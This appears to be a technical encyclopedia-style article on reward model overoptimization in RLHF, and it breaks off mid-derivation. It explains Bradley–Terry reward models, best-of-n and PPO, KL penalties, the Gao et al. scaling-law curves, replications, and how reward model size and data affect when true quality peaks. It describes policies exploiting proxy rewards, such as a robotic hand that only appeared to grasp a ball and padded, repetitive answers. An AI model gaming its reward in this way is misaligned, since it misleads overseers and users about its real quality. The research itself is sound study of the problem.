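# Reward model overoptimization: how true quality rises and then falls as a policy is trained against a learned reward

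## How a reward model is trained, optimized against and checked

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that occurs when developers go too far in training an AI system to score well on a learned measure of quality. The measure comes from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. As training goes on, predicted quality keeps rising, but true quality typically rises at first and then falls. Most research on the effect concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but the effect also appears in image generators, simulated robots and game-playing programs.

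Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model is called the policy during this last step, and the initial policy is the model before the step begins.

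### From comparisons to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and well-documented case, in which a team at OpenAI set out to train a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, the team gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the people who had written the posts, and asked hired labellers to pick the better of two. Each comparison produced a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label marking the better one. The team released 64,832 of these pairs.

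To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It assigns every item $i$ a strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $p_i$ gives

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

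The score is $r_i$. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An output that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance.

The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen output $y_c$ and rejected output $y_r$, this means minimizing the loss

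$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, falls towards zero as the chosen output's score rises above the rejected output's, and exceeds 0.69 when the rejected output scores higher.

These formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every output's score would leave every predicted preference unchanged. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning until a zero point is chosen. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries. The network also returns a score for any text, including text unlike anything in its training pairs, and the loss does not constrain the scores of these off-distribution outputs.

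### Two ways to optimize against the score

The simpler method, best-of-n, draws $n$ outputs from the initial policy, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change, and raising $n$ applies more optimization.

Reinforcement learning changes the parameters. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in most of the early work, the policy generates an output and the reward model scores the finished text. The algorithm then estimates the advantage $A$, meaning how much better the output did than expected, with the help of another network that predicts the expected reward. An update makes better-than-expected choices more probable and worse ones less so. To keep the steps small, PPO maximizes

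$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of a choice's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated the data. Once $\rho$ has left the band around 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further brings no gain on that batch. This limits a single update. It does not limit where thousands of them lead.

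For that purpose developers can add a penalty for leaving the initial policy behind. Stiennon and colleagues trained on the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces output $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They gave two reasons for it: the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model had trained. The penalty is optional. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the study that gave the field its main vocabulary, switched it off in all but one set of experiments, having found that it acted much like stopping the training early. Lambert reports that many recent set-ups for training models to reason leave it out altogether.

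### How far the policy has moved

The average of that logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. At 1 nat, the optimized policy's outputs are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable as they were before optimization, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times. Swapping the two policies generally changes the value, so the divergence is not a true distance, although researchers often call it "KL distance". Gao and colleagues treat it as a squared distance and use its square root, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, as the variable in their fitted curves.

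For reinforcement learning, researchers estimate the divergence from samples. For best-of-n there is a formula, and its derivation is short. Let $u$ be the share of the initial policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output. For a single random draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ there is $-1/n$, which gives

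$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| Samples drawn, n | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, best-of-n becomes expensive quickly. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, although many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample to equality is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most pick the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when the $n$ samples are very unlikely to include repeats, which is the case if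 no output has a probability above $\delta$ and $n^2\delta$ is far below 1. Paragraph-length free text will usually meet that condition, but one-word answers will not.

KL divergence is a safe measure of how much a policy has been optimized only when comparing runs of the same method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and that drift still adds to the divergence. A KL divergence of ten nats therefore reflects a different amount of optimization under PPO than under best-of-n.

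### Proxy reward, gold reward and the peak

The proxy reward is the score from the reward model that the policy is optimized against. Nobody directly observes what developers actually want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write it as a separate function $r^\star$ that the proxy only approximates. Experiments have to substitute a measurable score for $r^\star$, called the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model to provide both the gold reward and the labels for training the proxy.

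The proxy–gold gap is the proxy reward minus the gold reward at the same point of optimization. It measures how far the outputs fall short of their predicted quality. (Wang and colleagues subtract the proxy reward from the gold reward instead.) The two rewards must be on a common scale for the gap to be meaningful, so Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model to give the initial policy an average reward of zero, standardized the spread of the gold scores, and rescaled the proxies to match the gold model's preferences.

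The peak is the amount of optimization at which gold reward is highest. Overoptimization is the regime beyond the peak, where proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. Proxy reward can overstate improvement well before the peak. If it predicts a gain of two and the outputs improve by only one, training is still worth doing because the outputs are getting better.

Stiennon and colleagues used human preference as the gold reward and observed both the rise and the fall in quality. Labellers preferred summaries from lightly optimized policies to those from the initial policy, but liked the summaries less as optimization continued, until the reward model's predictions were anticorrelated with the labellers' choices. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

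Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model is trained on the right measure but performs worse on new data. An overoptimized policy is trained on the wrong measure, and may score just as well by that measure on new prompts. Testing the policy on new prompts therefore helps to tell the two apart. If the proxy reward drops on them, the policy has overfitted its training prompts. If the proxy reward holds up but the gold reward is down, the problem is the proxy.

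Usage of the terms "overfitting" and "overoptimization" varies. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that optimization "eventually overfits", and Gao and colleagues count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Lambert keeps the terms apart, which is more useful in practice because the remedies differ. Adding prompts will fix a policy that has overfitted its prompts but do little for a bad reward model. The two problems can also make each other worse. A reward model that overfits its preference pairs becomes a worse proxy, and Lambert notes that developers commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid this.

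### Where the proxy and true quality come apart

The most studied mismatch is between the reward model and the labels. Stiennon and colleagues measured one case by having labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy optimized against that model could gain reward by writing longer summaries than people want.

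Labels can also differ from what the labeller would decide after careful thought, because people choose in limited time and from what they can see. Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulated robotic hand, trained from human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the labellers' mistake more faithfully.

The remaining mismatch is between that considered judgment and what is good for the person who will use the system. Lambert observes that RLHF relies on the assumption that paid contractors' ratings in a controlled setting reflect what later users want. Even the people who design a task may judge by different standards. In the summarization project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Agreement was worse in an earlier project,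 where labellers approved summaries that its researchers thought fairly poor. That result doesn't show whether the labellers judged carelessly or valued something else.

### Five stand-ins for true quality

The choice of gold reward decides which of these mismatches an experiment can detect. The literature uses five.

- A larger reward model gives unlimited, cheap labels, enough to trace an entire curve. It can reveal only the mismatch between reward model and labels, and Gao and colleagues warn that even this may not transfer to human labels, because reward models correlate with one another.
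- An exact score, such as the points in a game or the known answer to a mathematics problem, removes the labeller's errors from the measurement. It exists for few tasks, and it can be narrow: as Wang and colleagues note, a check on the final answer misses faulty reasoning on the way to it.
- A stronger AI judge can grade open-ended answers in large numbers. It brings its own blind spots and stylistic biases, so outputs that merely suit the judge will look like improvements.
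- Human raters test directly whether people prefer the outputs. They are slow and costly (the summarization training set alone took thousands of labeller hours), they often disagree, and a convincing but wrong output can mislead them as it misled the original labellers.
- Deployed use is the only one of the five that involves the system's actual users. Their complaints, or their requests for a second answer, can expose faults that every earlier check missed. Developers rarely change one thing at a time between releases, however, which makes it hard to trace a decline to the reward model, and users too may approve of answers that do them no good.

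## The experiment with a gold reward model and its fitted curves

Tracing the rise and fall of quality with human raters would be very expensive. Measuring a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons, and neighbouring points on the curve may differ by less than that. Fitting a formula also requires many points for each of many reward models. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. Their experiment is the reference point for most later work on the subject.

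### How the experiment worked

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to make its GPT-3 language models follow instructions. The prompts also came from InstructGPT and covered a broad range of written requests. In most runs the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human-written demonstrations. It wrote pairs of answers, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring answer always received the "preferred" label. The team labelled 100,000 pairs, held back 10% for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. It dropped two smaller proxies that barely beat chance. It then optimized the policy against each remaining proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

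Human labellers are less consistent than this. The team tried drawing the labels at random, so that the worse answer sometimes won, but the results were noisier. A deterministic label is the same whether the better answer leads by 0.01 points or by 3, so it gives the proxy no information about the gold model's confidence. After the runs had finished, the team corrected for this by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to bring its predicted probabilities close to the gold model's on the validation pairs. Rescaling cannot change which of $n$ outputs ranks first, so best-of-n is unaffected, and the team thought an effect on PPO was unlikely.

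One pool of samples is enough for a whole best-of-n curve. Suppose the pool for a prompt holds $N$ outputs, sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward. The output in position $i$ wins a random draw of $n$ if the draw includes it and takes the other $n-1$ from the $i-1$ outputs below it. The chance of that is

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Averaging the gold scores with these chances as weights gives the expected gold reward for every $n$ up to $N$, with no further sampling.

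### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-n and another to reinforcement learning (RL):

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gold reward relative to the initial policy's average, in standard deviations of the gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data.

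Dividing the curves by $d$ makes the roles of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ easier to see. For best-of-n, the average gain per unit of distance is $\alpha - \beta d$, which starts at $\alpha$ and drops by $\beta$ with every further unit. For RL, it is $\alpha - \beta\log d$, which equals $\alpha$ at $d=1$ and drops by about $0.69\beta$ each time the distance doubles. The logarithm makes this decline much more gradual than the one for best-of-n. With either method, the average gain is higher when $\alpha$ is larger and reaches zero sooner when $\beta$ is larger.

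The team found both forms by trying candidates against its data. It did not derive them from a theory of reward models.

### Where the peak lies and what follows it

The peak is where the slope of the curve reaches zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = d^*(\alpha-\beta d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that expression is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For RL the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

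$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = d^*\big(\alpha - (\alpha-\beta)\big) = \beta d^*.$$

To see what happens beyond the peak, write the distance as a multiple of the peak distance, $d = x\,d^*$, and substitute. For best-of-n,

$$R_{\text{bon}}(x d^*) = x\,\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{x\alpha}{2}\right) = R^*\,x(2-x).$$

For RL, $\beta\log(xd^*) = \alpha-\beta+\beta\log x$, so

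$$R_{\text{RL}}(x d^*) = x\,d^*(\beta - \beta\log x) = R^*\,x(1-\ln x).$$

The coefficients cancel, so the position and height of the peak determine the rest of the curve. Every reward model optimized by the same method gives a curve of the same shape.

| Distance as a multiple of d* | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
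| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |

Quality falls back to the initial policy's level at twice the peak distance under best-of-n and at $e$ (about 2.72) times the peak distance under RL. Because KL divergence is the square of $d$, these points are at 4 and about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Both curves are flat near the top, so a small error in choosing when to stop loses little quality. Overshooting the peak distance by 10% loses 1% of the gain under best-of-n and about 0.5% under RL.

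With made-up coefficients of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n, gold reward peaks at $d=2$, which is 4 nats or about 147 samples per prompt, with a gain of one standard deviation. The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. A developer with these coefficients could therefore waste a lot of computing power but would be unlikely to end up below the starting level.

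RL offers less protection of this kind. With $\alpha=0.55$ and $\beta=0.2$ (also made up), gold reward peaks at $d=5.75$, or 33 nats, with a gain of 1.15, and returns to its starting level at about 245 nats. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence under RL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would therefore lose the whole gain in gold reward.

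The RL peak is also harder to predict. Raising $\alpha$ by 10% moves the peak 10% further out in the best-of-n example but 32% further out in the RL example, because the location of the RL peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. A small error in the fitted coefficients can therefore cause a large error in the recommended stopping point.

### How well the formulas hold up

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and a curve fitted to the earlier data extrapolated well. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had, although $d$ rose only from 2.4 to 3.2 because it is a square root. They also fitted the RL formula to the early part of their runs and extrapolated, but they had already seen the later data when they chose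 its form.

The RL formula is certainly wrong close to the initial policy. Its slope, $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero, which would mean that the gold reward rises infinitely fast with $d$ at the start of training. The team knew this and tried alternatives. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ gives a finite slope at the origin but extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, $d(\alpha-\beta d^{\gamma})$, adds a third coefficient and fitted best with $\gamma$ close to zero, where it behaves much like a logarithm. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the best-of-n formula, so the two forms are related, but the RL data favoured the slower decline that a small $\gamma$ produces.

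The proxy reward was harder to fit. Under best-of-n it looks almost linear in $d$, but it bends slightly, and a linear fit did not work well. Fitting the gold reward's formulas to it gave much smaller values of $\beta$ and underestimated the proxy reward at higher divergences. The formulas can therefore estimate the gold reward, but they predict the gap between the proxy and gold rewards poorly.

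The smooth rise and fall in the curves appears only after averaging over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave differently. Gao and colleagues give the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", chosen by a proxy with 12 million parameters. At $n=10$ the chosen answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At $n=100$ it was a confused description of a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher and the gold model scored at −0.34. At $n=30{,}000$ it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score is itself a model's rating and can be wrong, as when it placed the pothole answer above the sponge.

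### Why gold reward rises with the square root of KL

A later paper explains the early part of the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the gold rewards of possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They then use a standard inequality from information theory. For a policy with KL divergence $K$ from the initial one, and for any positive number $t$,

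$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, or about $1.41\,\sigma d$. Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than about 1.41 standard deviations per unit of distance, even with a perfect reward model. Because this limit is proportional to $d$, $d$ is a more natural variable than the KL divergence. The RL formula exceeds the limit near the origin, which is a second reason to distrust it there.

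Aouad and colleagues also prove that a finite number of comparisons limits the gain, however far the policy moves. This result doesn't explain why gold reward would fall, so the $\beta$ term remains unexplained. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, so its average prediction remains correct after optimization, which isn't guaranteed for a trained network. The assumption of normality also holds only approximately. In the four prompts whose gold scores they examined closely, all the distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

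### Reinforcement learning, best-of-n and the KL penalty

RL reaches a larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n because each RL update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, whereas best-of-n only chooses among samples from the initial policy.

Gao and colleagues found that much of the difference between RL and best-of-n disappears when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Early on, RL needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak. Proxy reward is the better measure for comparing the methods because both are designed to raise it. It is less useful for planning a run because the team had no reliable formula for it.

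In runs with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the team found that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. Penalties of different strengths made the policy settle at different divergences, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward without improving the outputs.

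The finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping is a fair summary of one set of runs, but a weak basis for leaving the penalty out elsewhere. The team mostly used default PPO settings and reported evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to them. PPO's own clipping also slows the policy's drift, and the team could not say why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

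### Repeating the experiment with open models

Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results in a second setting, WebGPT, in which a model answers questions using a web browser. Both experiments used closed OpenAI models, so outsiders could not rerun them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the set-up from public parts. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for learning from feedback.

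Under PPO, gold reward followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. The decline was also visible in the text. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model named the right airport, then repeated in sentence after sentence that it was a major hub and a popular destination.

Best-of-n gave a less clear result. The team drew up to 12,500 samples per prompt, or 8.4 nats, which took about 700 hours of processor time for 1,000 prompts. They found overoptimization difficult to observe with clean labels, but it became visible after they flipped 25% of the labels at random. Under the formula, a curve still rising at 8.4 nats peaks beyond $d=2.9$, so the clean-label runs may have stopped before the peak. Averages also hid differences between runs. Of five reward models trained on identical data with different random seeds, some overoptimized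 and at least one did not.

Coste and colleagues call their reproduction qualitative, and they do not check the fitted coefficients. Their PPO divergences also cannot safely be compared with those of Gao and colleagues, because the estimator they describe averages half the squared log ratio between the two policies, which approximates KL divergence only when the policies are close. Applied to whole outputs with a log ratio of 10, it would give 50.

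Their results on the KL penalty are consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping. With noisy labels and a single reward model, a penalty of 0.2 removed the downturn but left the policy with clearly lower gold reward than it could have reached, as expected if the penalty stopped the policy before its peak. The team got better results by training several reward models and optimizing a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. Together with a penalty of only 0.01, this prevented overoptimization under PPO without noticeably reducing performance.

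Two of the most recent studies used newer and stronger models. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama family as the gold reward model, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family, and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. They studied how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data, and did not refit $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

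In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters using RL with a KL penalty of 0.005. They defined gold reward as the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1. Proxy reward rose steadily, but gold reward levelled off and never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, while the share of the proxy gain that it did not match grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The average share at the end of training ranged from 41% to 66% across the pairings of policy and proxy.

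The authors attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. This is plausible, since Gao and colleagues had switched the penalty off and a penalized policy eventually stops moving. But the direct evidence is limited to an exploratory run with a weaker penalty of 0.001. Gold reward fell 0.067 from its peak in that run, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. That larger fall is still within the range of the main runs.

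Developers of new reward-modelling methods now routinely test them with a gold model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three kinds of reward model, using up to 405 samples per prompt and a gold model built on Mistral-7B. The outputs chosen by the ordinary Bradley–Terry proxy had the highest proxy scores of the three but the lowest gold scores. *APLOT* (2025), which uses a 27-billion-parameter gold model, reports that gold reward kept rising throughout the range tested with its training method. Such results can show that one proxy is better than another, but they are weaker evidence that a method has removed the peak, because a better proxy may only have moved it beyond the last point measured. The first test, for example, stopped at 5 nats.

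### Whether one reward model can judge another

The policy, the proxy reward models and the gold reward model in the original experiment all belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the proxies were trained on labels from the gold model. If the proxy and gold models process text in similar ways, the gold model may overrate the same answers as the proxy. Gold reward would then keep rising after a person had noticed the decline, and the measured peak would come too late. Gao and colleagues warn about correlated reward models for this reason.

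The gold model could also score text too low. It learned from a limited set of comparisons, and an optimized policy eventually produces text unlike anything in that set. Some of the measured fall could therefore be scoring error rather than a real loss of quality.

The main defence of the design is that the gold reward model is much larger than the reward model trained to imitate it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this resembles the real situation, in which a large network imitates human judgment. The comparison is reasonable for capacity, but people also differ from reward models in ways that a larger network of the same kind does not reproduce.

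The replications address part of the objection. Aouad and colleagues used Qwen3 proxies with a gold model from the Llama family, so their results do not depend on a shared base model. The RL runs by Wang, Du and colleagues are a weaker check because they used Qwen and Llama proxies, and the gold reward included models related to both. The same team tested a related worry, that a policy might more easily exploit a reward model that shares its pretraining. They trained proxies from three families on the same preference data, matched them for accuracy, and compared related with unrelated pairs of policy and proxy. Before any optimization, related proxies scored the policy's outputs about 0.1 standard deviations too generously. They detected no increase in this advantage during optimization. At 4 nats of RL, the unmatched share of the proxy gain differed by 0.2 percentage points between related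 and unrelated pairs (95% interval about ±10 points). A large effect is unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

That experiment varied the relation between policy and proxy, but the original objection concerns the relation between proxy and gold. The best available check on that is an outside judge. Two judges from the Gemma 4 family, unrelated to any of the policies, agreed with the gold reward on 85% and 86% of test pairs. In the runs that paired a Qwen policy with a Qwen proxy, they also preferred the final policy's answers to the initial policy's about two-thirds of the time, which supports the finding that gold reward had levelled off well above its starting point. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91% of pairs, but they come from the same series of reward models and are less independent than their different base models suggest. Changing the architecture does not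 fix faults in the preference data. If the gold model's training labels favoured confident but wrong answers, the gold model would tend to score such answers highly too, and a proxy that copied the error would look more accurate.

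## Reward model size, amount of preference data and label noise

Developers can train a larger reward model, collect more comparisons or reduce label errors to optimize a policy further before its true quality starts to fall. Experiments with gold reward models show the effect of reward model size fairly clearly. The evidence on the amount of data is less clear, and very few studies have measured how label errors affect when true quality peaks.

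### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the size of the proxy. Under best-of-n, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. Under RL, $\alpha$ was nearly independent of size, so they could use one value of $\alpha$ for every proxy and describe the effect of size through $\beta$ alone, which fell as the proxies grew.

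The RL formula gives a gold reward of $\alpha$ at $d=1$, so proxies of every size should do equally well there. The curves separate as the policy moves further from its starting point, so the difference a larger reward model makes should be small at first and become large over a long run.

It should also move the peak much further out, because the peak distance under RL is $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, which grows faster and faster as $\beta$ steadily falls. The table uses made-up coefficients, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.55.

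| β | Peak distance d* | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 5.8 | 33 | 1.15 |
| 0.18 | 7.8 | 61 | 1.41 |
| 0.16 | 11.4 | 131 | 1.83 |

If $\beta$ follows a logarithmic trend, each row corresponds to multiplying the reward model's size by the same factor. Best-of-n is less sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha$ fixed, lowering $\beta$ by 10% moves its peak 11% further out and makes it 11% higher.

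The trend in $\beta$ cannot continue indefinitely, because $\beta$ would reach zero at a finite reward model size and the peak in true quality would disappear. Gao and colleagues tested reward models over a thousandfold range of sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Applying their fit to a much larger reward model would be a guess.

Coste and colleagues saw a similar benefit from larger reward models in their open reproduction, with 25% of the labels flipped. Their largest proxy had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, but still left plenty of room for improvement. When they chose the best of 12,500 answers by the average score of five such reward models, the result beat a single model's choice on 72% of prompts, compared with 58% for proxies of 7 million parameters. PPO made slower progress against the largest proxy, so they doubled the run to 6,000 steps. Comparing large and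 small reward models after the same number of steps can therefore be misleading, because the policies may be at different points on their curves.

### The amount of preference data

In the original experiment, Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 12 million parameters on different numbers of comparisons. They found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but they could not find a simple rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depended on the amount of data.

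Reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimizing against them brought little gain. Above that threshold, all the models improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

The team suspected that the small training sets might simply involve too few training steps, so it trained some reward models for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as those four passes, reduced it to 0.655. The extra comparisons also raised the gold score substantially, while the extra passes did not change it.

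The 2,000-comparison threshold may be specific to that set-up. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models did not need much less data to pass it, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI. A newer paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also points to a lower threshold for some models. Its modified 2-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 1,000 pairs, was as accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, as an ordinary one trained on 20,000. However, accuracy on RewardBench doesn't show how far a policy could safely optimize against the model.

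The evidence is mixed on whether a reward model's validation loss predicts its robustness to optimization. If it did, a developer could choose between a larger reward model and more data by comparing losses. Gao and colleagues proposed that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this using best-of-1,000 sampling. Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among five reward models that differed only in their random seed. The one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

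These findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues compared reward models across a wide range of losses and averaged most of their results over several seeds, whereas the five models in the later study had very similar losses. Validation loss is therefore a reasonable guide to whether more data or a larger model has helped, but a poor way to pick the best of several reward models with similar losses. It is also measured only on outputs similar to those in the training pairs, and an optimized policy will produce different ones.

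### A law for the amount of data

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed the rule that the earlier work had lacked. For a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons and a policy allowed to move $K$ nats from its starting point, they argue that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

When $K$ is small, the policy has not moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving further does not help without more data.

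The argument simplifies optimization to a selection problem. The possible responses form a fixed set, and their gold rewards are again independent normal draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The pairs for the $M$ comparisons are chosen without knowing the rewards or the future prompts. The initial policy picks a suitable response without regard to reward, so its average gold reward is $\mu$. The optimized policy can use the comparisons to choose a better one.

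For any function $f$ of the outcome, the average of $f$ under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the initial policy. Let $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Because the initial policy ignores rewards, $R$ is normally distributed under it, and the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ shows that the average gain is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest when $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

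The limit from the data takes a few more steps.

1. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns $\mu$ on average and gains nothing.
2. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of $Z$, the amount by which the best suitable response in the comparisons exceeds $\mu$ (or zero if none does). On average, at most $2pM$ responses in the comparisons suit the prompt.
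3. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials. The average of $e^{tZ}$ is therefore at most $1+2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$.
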